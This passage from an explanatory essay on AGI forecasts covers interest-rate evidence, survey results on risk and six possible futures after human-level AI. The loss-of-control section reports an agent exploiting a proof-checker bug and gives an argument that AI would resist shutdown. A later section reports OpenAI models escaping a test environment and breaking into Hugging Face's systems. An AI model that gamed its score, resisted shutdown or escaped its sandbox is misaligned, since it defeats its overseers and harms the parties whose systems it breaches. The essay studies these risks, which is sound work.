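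The definition is too strict because a system that could do every desk job would fail if it couldn't build the car. It is also too lenient, since a system that passed all four tests might still be unable to run a café for a month. The people who choose to answer tend to be unusually interested in AI. They may also have to wait years for their score, so points motivate them less than they would on a question about next month's election.

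Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the same criteria, gives an expected year of 2036. This doesn't necessarily contradict Metaculus, because the expected year is an average, and very late dates raise an average more than a median.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have more at stake than Metaculus points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. The same should happen if people expect AI to kill everyone, because savings are useless to the dead. A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

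*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *ρ* is how much people prefer having money now, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1 and growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were far below that. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. They prefer interest rates to share prices as evidence because faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), adds evidence that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

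Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors aren't confident AI will soon transform the economy, but much weaker evidence that they consider it unlikely. If everyone knew that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in 20 years, a 30-year loan would pay about 12% a year, the average of 20 years at 3% and ten at 31%. But if the jump had only a 20% chance of happening, the loan would pay about 3.7%, barely more than the 3% it would pay with no chance of a jump. This is because most of a loan's value to the lender comes from futures in which people stay relatively poor and need the money. A 20% chance of human extinction within the 30 years would also raise the rate by only about 0.7 percentage points.

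Ordinary economic changes can hide an effect that small. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.5% when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, and about 2.5% in 2025. Investors preparing for AI may have contributed to the increase, but heavier government borrowing could also explain it.

Economists also dispute how expectations about AI affect saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can mean new goods as well as more of the same ones. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra 50 years of healthy life might save more, which would push interest rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) argues that rates would rise if people's wealth determines their share of the future AI economy. People would then want to own capital even when it earns little,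 so they would demand a higher interest rate to lend their money instead, possibly long before the technology arrives.

Investors who expect AGI soon could bet that interest rates will rise, and if the market is wrong, their bets would help correct it. But they might have to wait decades to be paid, and the money would be worth little to them if AI had already made everyone rich or killed everyone.

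### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasts that move in the same direction do less to confirm one another when they rely on the same evidence. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano all published forecasts of very fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presents all three as responses to the METR report on Anthropic. They interpreted the report separately, and Patel was also responding to the results in mathematics, but much of their new evidence came from the same source.

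Suppose you start with a 20% chance of AGI by some date, or odds of 1 to 4, and the METR report doubles those odds. Your estimate should rise to 33%. If you then double the odds again for each of three people who have read the same report, you will reach 80% without having learned anything more about AI.

The overlap extends well beyond one report. Lifland also helped lead Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose AGI estimates 80,000 Hours lists as separate evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict METR's time horizons, and Metaculus forecasters can read all of this work before they answer. Even the different extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues depend heavily on data from one company, Anthropic.

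Bond prices and Davidson's priors are largely independent of METR, but neither helps much in judging whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2045. Other organizations' measurements of different kinds of work are more informative. So far, OpenAI's and Google's internal data and Epoch AI's office tasks all suggest that AI is much further from doing ordinary jobs than METR's horizons imply. These results are a good reason to doubt a 2027 date, but none of them shows how long it will take to close the remaining gap.

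## Which long-term outcomes do researchers consider possible, and how likely?

Researchers take seriously at least six possible futures after human-level AI arrives, ranging from decades of ordinary economic change to human extinction. Their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because several could happen together. For example, an economy could grow very fast under a dictator.

### Slow change, as with electricity

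Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that AI is a "normal" technology. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, they class AI with earlier technological revolutions such as electricity. They write that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and then people and organizations change how they work. The last stage is usually the slowest. A hospital can take a day to install a program that reads X-rays, but it may need years to test the program on its own patients, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganize its staff. On this view, even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy, giving people time to notice and fix problems. Narayanan sums up the effect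 on work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." On catastrophic risks, he writes, "We have work to do but we're on track."

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This is good evidence that AI tools can spread without replacing the people who use them. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because none of those models can do a radiologist's whole job.

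The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI may differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. A human-level AI could rewrite a hospital's software and retrain its staff, whereas electricity could not redesign the factories that adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the delay comes from laws, safety testing and human habits, which smarter machines would not remove. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that nobody can predict social effects from the technology alone. The harm done by chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many expected has not happened. This unpredictability is also a reason to doubt confident predictions that society will adjust smoothly.

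In the spring of 2026, the experts on the LEAP panel gave AI on average a 35% chance of being the "technology of the century" by 2040, like electricity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They gave 24% to "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and 11% to "technology of the epoch", like the rise of humans. So they thought AI was as likely to surpass electricity in importance as to match it, and gave about a 30% chance that it would be less important. These figures don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because 2040 may be too early to see effects that take decades. The scale also measures only importance, so a catastrophe would score highly too.

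### Very fast growth

In the second future, AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has. A shortage of people limits growth today, because a country can build machines much faster than it can raise and train workers. If AI could do every job, companies could spend their profits on more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more. AI systems doing research would also produce new ideas faster. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which these two feedback loops keep raising the growth rate. It also cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who in 2024 gave "explosive growth" about a 50% chance by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor.

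How much growth AI produces depends heavily on how broadly it can do human work. But it could produce decades of extraordinary growth without taking over all work. Suppose AI did 90% of the economy's work for free and people still had to do the other 10%. If everyone moved into that 10%, output could rise tenfold before this source of growth ran out. Spread over 25 years, that is almost 10% growth a year.

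The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI will soon do anything close to 90% of tasks. In 2024 he estimated that realistic near-term adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks AI could affect are worth little or hard to automate reliably. His estimate covers near-term tools, while the models of explosive growth assume machines that can replace people, so both could be right.

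Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. Each person gave an overall forecast and another assuming "rapid" AI progress. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s.

| | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
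|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy that grows 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, and one that grows 3.5% doubles in about 20. The economists therefore expected rapid AI progress to cause a boom like the one after World War II, but not explosive growth. The typical economist gave only a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7% a year in that scenario.

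This is surprising because the rapid scenario is extreme. In it, AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, and robots could work in any home or factory. The economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% today. AI would cause about half the decline, or some 10 million lost jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

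Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts for the economy of 2050 differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI will improve. AI's successes in mathematics since the survey may therefore have changed few minds about economic growth. The survey took eight hours on average and only about 3% of the experts contacted finished it, so these economists may not be typical of the profession.

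A few months later, LEAP's experts also forecast a boom. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill about 500,000 people in 2050 instead of 1.65 million. But they expect poorer countries to gain much less growth than rich ones. They also expect the world's average life satisfaction to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI improves.

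### Permanent concentration of power

AI could make a country rich without making most of its people rich. Korinek has modeled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless the government redistributes income. If a small group controlled the machines, it might also gain political power that nobody could take back, an outcome researchers call "lock-in".

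Dictators have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak documents or go on strike. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI loyal only to the leader could remove this protection by doing those jobs. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had argued in 2022 that such a regime could last for an extremely long time. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but AI systems could store exact copies of a regime's goals, check themselves for drift and keep enforcing those goals indefinitely.

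Few people doubt that a dictator would want such a system, but it is much less clear that one group could get far enough ahead of everyone else to impose it. Several companies and at least two countries have advanced AI, and rivals with similar systems could resist. The main counterargument is that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. If AI improves more steadily, one group is much less likely to dominate the world, although a government could still use AI to entrench itself at home.

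In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In May and June 2026, LEAP's experts forecast a related outcome, the number of the ten largest economies that will be authoritarian. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that two currently are, China and Russia. The median expert expected about the same number through 2040, but gave about a 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five if AI progress is rapid. These forecasts don't measure the chance of lock-in, because a country that becomes authoritarian by 2040 could be a democracy again by 2060.

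### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, those institutions have less reason to care what people want.

Each step could look sensible. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human approval, and a government that lives off taxes on AI companies may listen to them more than to its unemployed citizens. Some oil states already show part of this pattern, since a government that gets its money from oil depends less on its people. The changes could also reinforce one another, because rich companies run by AI could lobby for laws that give AI more responsibility. Eventually, people might be unable to reverse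 the process or even to get what they need to live.

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that people would still have votes and own shares. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians still court them. If AI systems reliably did what their owners and voters wanted, they could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them prevent it. One could reply, in line with the argument, that votes and property rights protect people only while courts, police and armies enforce them. Retired people today depend on institutions staffed by human beings who expect to grow old themselves. The argument is persuasive about incentives but less persuasive that people would lose their influence, because that would require them to keep failing to protect themselves over many years.

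### Loss of control

In the fifth future, AI systems themselves take control from people, perhaps killing everyone. The ESPAI surveys quote a short version of the argument by Stuart Russell. With one further step that an outright takeover requires, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone builds a system that is extremely good at choosing actions that achieve its goals.
2. Those goals differ from what people want, because human values are very hard to specify.
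3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the system seeks resources and resists shutdown.
4. People notice too late, or cannot stop a system that plans better than they do.

Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the most pessimistic version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

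In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 54% of the AI researchers asked thought Russell's argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and only 5% thought the problem was not real. While 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI, only 31% thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

The second step already has some experimental support. The AI agent that exploited a bug in a proof checker, for example, pursued its score instead of the task its designers had in mind. The third step is more doubtful, because it fits a machine that single-mindedly pursues one fixed goal, and a language model trained on human writing may not work that way. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent thought only one of them, "take actions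 to attain power", was less likely than not. People who worry about loss of control reply that companies are training AI to pursue long projects independently, which rewards the planning and persistence that could make a badly chosen goal dangerous.

Some LEAP forecasters also doubted the fourth step. They expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Such warnings would not help if a capable system waited to cause harm until it could no longer be stopped.

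### Societies that include digital minds

The first five futures concern how AI affects people, but in the sixth, some computers also have experiences of their own. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. In early 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds.

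The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them. The median estimate was a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Because programs are easy to copy, the number of digital minds could then grow very fast. Assuming that the first one is a machine learning system created by 2040, the median respondent thought that within five years digital minds could together have as much capacity for happiness and suffering as a billion people.

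This future depends on whether running the right program is enough to produce experience, which philosophers have not settled. If Searle was right that it isn't, a society might spend money and political effort protecting machines that feel nothing, possibly at people's expense. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should start preparing anyway. If digital minds can suffer and nobody has prepared, companies could mistreat enormous numbers of them without realizing it.

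The respondents disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly toward good. They expected the public to be divided over whether such minds existed and to underestimate how much they could feel. Some also saw a conflict between protecting digital minds and preventing loss of control, because monitoring an AI system or shutting it down might harm a digital mind, and laws to protect digital minds might make dangerous systems harder to control.

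Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important. The respondents also seem to expect AGI unusually soon, since the median respondent gave digital minds a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and nearly nine in ten thought they were unlikely to arrive before AGI. The 2050 date has better support, because a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, by Dreksler, Caviola and others, also found a median of 2050 for AI with subjective experience.

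### The odds of good and bad outcomes

In 2023, ESPAI's organizers asked 2,704 researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will eventually exist and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. AI Impacts published the results.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for example if human flourishing increases rapidly | 10% | 23% |
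| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for example if humanity dies out | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 75%, because each row has a different middle respondent. The averages add up to 100%, with a 52% chance of a good outcome and a 27% chance of a bad one.

Many respondents thought HLMI could turn out either very well or very badly. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

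Respondents also answered one of three more specific questions:

| What AI Impacts asked for | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that *human inability to control* advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it *within the next 100 years* | 5% | 14.4% |

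The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The organizers assigned the questions at random, so the higher answer is probably a framing effect. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

These questions all cover more than extinction. A world where everyone survives but permanently loses all influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, would also count. In AI Impacts' FAQ on the survey, Grace says that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%, since some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. A headline such as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore misleading.

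Other surveys of the period gave lower figures. When Zhang and colleagues asked a similar five-part question in 2019, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament's question was narrower than ESPAI's, covering only extinction.

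### The odds of a catastrophe

LEAP's 2026 figures are more recent and concern a more precisely defined event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

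The overall risk depends on how likely each kind of progress is. The economists in Karger's survey gave slow progress a 39% chance, rapid progress 14%, and something in between 47%. If the risk in the middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 is about 3% to 7%. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two different groups.

That range is close to ESPAI's 5%, but the two figures cover different outcomes. LEAP's includes a catastrophe that killed a fifth of humanity, even if the survivors recovered completely, while only ESPAI's includes a peaceful but permanent loss of human influence.

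Assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. AI thus accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated risk in this scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

The experts considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and mistakes by AI in critical infrastructure.

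### What researchers mention unprompted

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London got very different results when they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

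In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting the answers into categories by hand. In related categories, another 4.0% of answers were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about unspecified dangers, and 1.0% about disempowerment. An answer could belong to up to three categories, so at most 12% of respondents named any of these worries.

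This doesn't contradict ESPAI, because ESPAI measured how likely respondents thought an extreme outcome was, while the London question measured which single worry they put first. Someone can think AI has a 5% chance of ending human civilization but worry more about misinformation, which is already here. A 5% risk may also not come to mind until somebody asks about it.

When people are asked for only one worry, every worry looks rare. The next table compares the London answers with answers to an ESPAI question in which respondents rated how much concern each problem on a list deserved. The categories match only roughly.

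| Problem | ESPAI: "substantial" or "extreme" concern | London: named as the biggest worry |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 86% | 8.8% |
| Economic inequality | 71% | 3.8% |
| Loss of work | 47% | 7.1% |

The 3.4% for existential risk shows that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, which readers of ESPAI's results alone might not have guessed. It is poor evidence that they dismiss the risk, just as the right-hand column is poor evidence that they don't care about inequality.

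Prompted questions have weaknesses too. A list can suggest a worry that respondents would not have had on their own, and a percentage box requires a number even from someone who has no real estimate. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI for treating researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and think its questions reveal little about how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. Grace answers that every policy on AI already rests on guesses about the future, and that rough guesses by well-informed people are better than unstated ones by whoever is in charge.

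Most people invited to either survey did not respond. Grace gives the London survey's response rate as 4%, which matches its 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% because they count everyone who started the survey. ESPAI's 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is probably the fairer comparison. The London team offered no payment and reported no attempt to measure whether people with certain opinions were more likely to reply. People tired of hearing about extinction might have replied to say what they thought really mattered, but so might people who feared extinction.

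### 5%, or one in 15 million?

Estimates of the chance of extinction can depend far more on how the question is worded than on who answers it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 survey of college graduates, the median estimate fell from 5% to one in 15 million when respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

If AI researchers are equally sensitive to the format, ESPAI's 5% may mean little more than "unlikely". Grace defends the figure on three grounds. First, someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Second, many respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe they all meant a tiny chance. Third, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than the others', although careful thought should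 have cleared up a simple confusion about small numbers.

The first two points make it unlikely that the 5% is just a rounding error. People who have no definite estimate could still be choosing 5% because it feels small but respectable. The last point is weaker, because people who already consider AI dangerous are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

The "1 in X" answers may be no more accurate. Most people have never estimated a one-in-a-million chance, and an example about lightning may push them toward tiny numbers just as a percentage box pushes them toward large ones. The experiment both changed the format and added the examples, so it can't show which of the two mattered. Grace knows of no other study that has found the effect. ESPAI's organizers could test whether the effect applies to AI researchers by randomly giving some of them the new format, some the examples, and some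 both.

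## Should governments and researchers plan for it now?

A 5% chance of disaster would justify far more preparation than a chance of one in 15 million. The decision also depends on what preparation costs, whether it works and whether it could make matters worse. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast but make different choices, because they may weigh security against innovation differently.

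### The chance need not be high

In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark argued in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a "non-negligible" chance of human-level AI was enough to justify a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. They did not argue that human-level AI was close, or even likely.

They gave two examples of eminent experts who had dismissed a technology too soon. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called atomic energy "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. In 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge", and a probe flew past Venus six years later.

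Two examples prove little, since anyone can find as many on the other side. Simon and Minsky were eminent too, and the machines they promised did not come. People also forget the experts who correctly dismissed perpetual motion. But the examples do suggest that an expert's confident dismissal isn't enough to put a technology's probability very close to zero. If experts who rule out a technology are right 19 times in 20, a planner still has to allow for the 5% chance that they are wrong.

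Comparing research to insurance overstates how reliable research is. An insurer pays if the house burns down, but a research program may produce nothing useful, which makes it more like an untested fire extinguisher.

Much of the proposed research would be useful even if human-level AI never arrived. The aim was to find better ways to prove that software meets its specification, check that the specification is what people really want, protect systems from attackers, and correct a system after something has gone wrong, all of which a hospital needs when it buys a diagnostic program.

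In January 2017, researchers and executives met at Asilomar in California and adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because experts don't agree on any. Another is that advanced AI should be "planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources". Conitzer, who attended an event at Asilomar that year, remembers that the academics there disliked speculation because earlier overpromising had damaged their field's reputation. Agreement is more impressive when it includes such people. But the word "commensurate" leaves most of the dispute unresolved, since someone who thinks the risk is tiny could sign the principle and spend nothing.

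### Weighing the cost against the loss

A simple calculation shows how high the probability has to be. Preparation is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of the loss, *r* is the share of the loss that preparation would prevent, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost of preparing. Suppose that preparation costs 1 unit and would cut a loss of 1,000 units by 2%. It saves 20 units if the disaster happens, so it pays if the probability is above 1/20, or 5%.

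The relevant probability is that of disaster, which is lower than that of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, and a 25% chance of leading to disaster if it does, should use 5%. The threshold lies within the rough estimate of 3% to 7% for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100.

But the loss of 1,000 units is only an illustration, and it is probably much too low for a catastrophe that would kill about 820 million people. Even if each life were valued at $100,000, far less than rich countries use when they write safety regulations, the loss would be $82 trillion. A $1 billion program that cut this loss by 2% would be worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe were above about 0.06%.

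Spending $1 billion might not achieve a 2% reduction. The next table uses the original example and changes only the share of the loss that preparation prevents.

| Share of the loss prevented | Probability above which preparation pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.1% | Never |

Nobody has measured this share for any AI policy, and surveys of when AGI will arrive don't measure it either. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. If preparation backfires, the share is negative, and a higher probability weakens the case for preparing.

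The formula also omits a reason to spend more. Homeowners pay more for insurance than they can expect to get back, or insurers would make no profit, but they are right to buy it because they could not afford to rebuild without it. For the same reason, a loss from which humanity could never recover justifies spending more on precautions than the formula implies.

### Preparation takes years

The calculation does not cover when to start. If preparation were quick, it would make sense to wait until the danger was clearer and then spend the money well. Planners who want to start now think there may not be time to wait. If a ten-year research program starts in 2030, the LEAP experts' answers imply at least a one-in-five chance that AGI will arrive before the program finishes.

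Laws also take a long time to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered. In a survey of 350 foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035.

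The main unfinished technical work is alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

Researchers who start early may prepare for the wrong technology. Much of the theoretical work on AI safety before 2015 concerned agents with explicitly programmed goals, and today's language models are not built that way. Other early work proved more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by having people choose which of two short clips showed better behavior. OpenAI later used a later version of that method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Early research can therefore help with systems nobody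 had foreseen, although it would have been hard to predict which project would.

Very short timelines pose a different problem. If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some laboratory leaders expect, most of the institution-building that Sarma and colleagues recommend may not be finished in time. They call this an argument for urgency. That holds for measures that people can finish in a year or two, such as better computer security, but urgency won't make a ten-year research program useful in 2028.

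### Waiting for a clear warning

Governments could also wait for an unmistakable sign and then act quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

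Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm lets each person know that everyone else knows about the fire too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought AGI would have no equivalent, because each new achievement would be an ambiguous sign that other people were ignoring. Even inventors can miss the signs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

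The essay shows that the lack of an alarm is poor evidence of safety. As Yudkowsky said, it does not show that AGI is near. Katja Grace objected in 2021 that people often act on dangers without anything like a fire alarm. For example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while scientists were still working out the details.

Events in the summer of 2026 were a rough test of Yudkowsky's claim. During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman described it as the first safety incident he had felt physically, according to the Chinese technology news site Huxiu (*AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制*, 2026). About a week later, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). John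 Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", which is almost exactly the purpose Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm served.

So there was a warning of sorts, and many people in the industry responded. But the signatories asked only for tools for slowing down, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later. Anyone who plans to wait for a warning should also decide beforehand what would count as one, because people with a reason to keep going can explain away almost any single event.

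### Objections that weakened as AI improved

In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known argument against planning. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives there yet, so the problem is remote, and anyone trying to solve it now would have to guess at future conditions.

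Russell replied that the comparison leaves out what people are doing to bring the problem about. If humanity were spending heavily on a plan to move to Mars, it would be odd not to ask what the settlers would breathe. This reply was already reasonable in 2015, but Ng could fairly answer that nobody was close to building human-level AI. That answer is harder to defend now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem and agents have broken out of a test environment. Researchers also have real systems to study, so they no longer have to guess about everything.

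Another objection is that arguments for planning rely on tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if the future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives, then reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸). By that reasoning, almost any project that might conceivably prevent extinction would be worth more than curing malaria. In a similar puzzle, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward tomorrow so large that even a minute chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over, but reasoning that leads to that conclusion is probably flawed.

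The objection was stronger when few experts thought an AI catastrophe had more than a negligible chance of happening. At a probability of 5%, or even 1%, the case for planning doesn't depend on counting 10¹⁶ future lives. The $82 trillion estimate included only people who would die in the catastrophe and assigned a low dollar value to each life.

It still applies to many individual projects. A research team may claim that its work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. If 820 million lives are at stake, that would save 820 lives on average, a large benefit for a small team to produce. But nobody can distinguish an effect of one in a million from no effect, or from slight harm. Even if the disaster's probability is no longer tiny, the project's effect on that probability is tiny, and the 820 lives are as speculative as the stranger's reward.

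### Present harms and vague goals

The other objections do not depend on AGI being far off, so better AI does not weaken them in the same way. One is that planning for AGI distracts people from harm that AI does now. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues answered a call for a six-month pause by arguing that talk of powerful future minds draws attention away from the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, raised a similar objection to the 2023 ESPAI survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined to take part because many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

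In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that attention to AI's existential risks distracts from its immediate harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about parliaments and research funders, who must divide limited time and money.

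How much reducing AI's present harms competes with preparing for more advanced AI depends on the policy. A requirement to report serious incidents helps people whom AI harms today and also provides warning of worse harms to come. Research on controlling a superintelligence does little for someone who lost a job because of a biased hiring program. That person would still have a claim on the government's attention even if AGI were certain to arrive in 2030, so no forecast can settle how to divide the budget.

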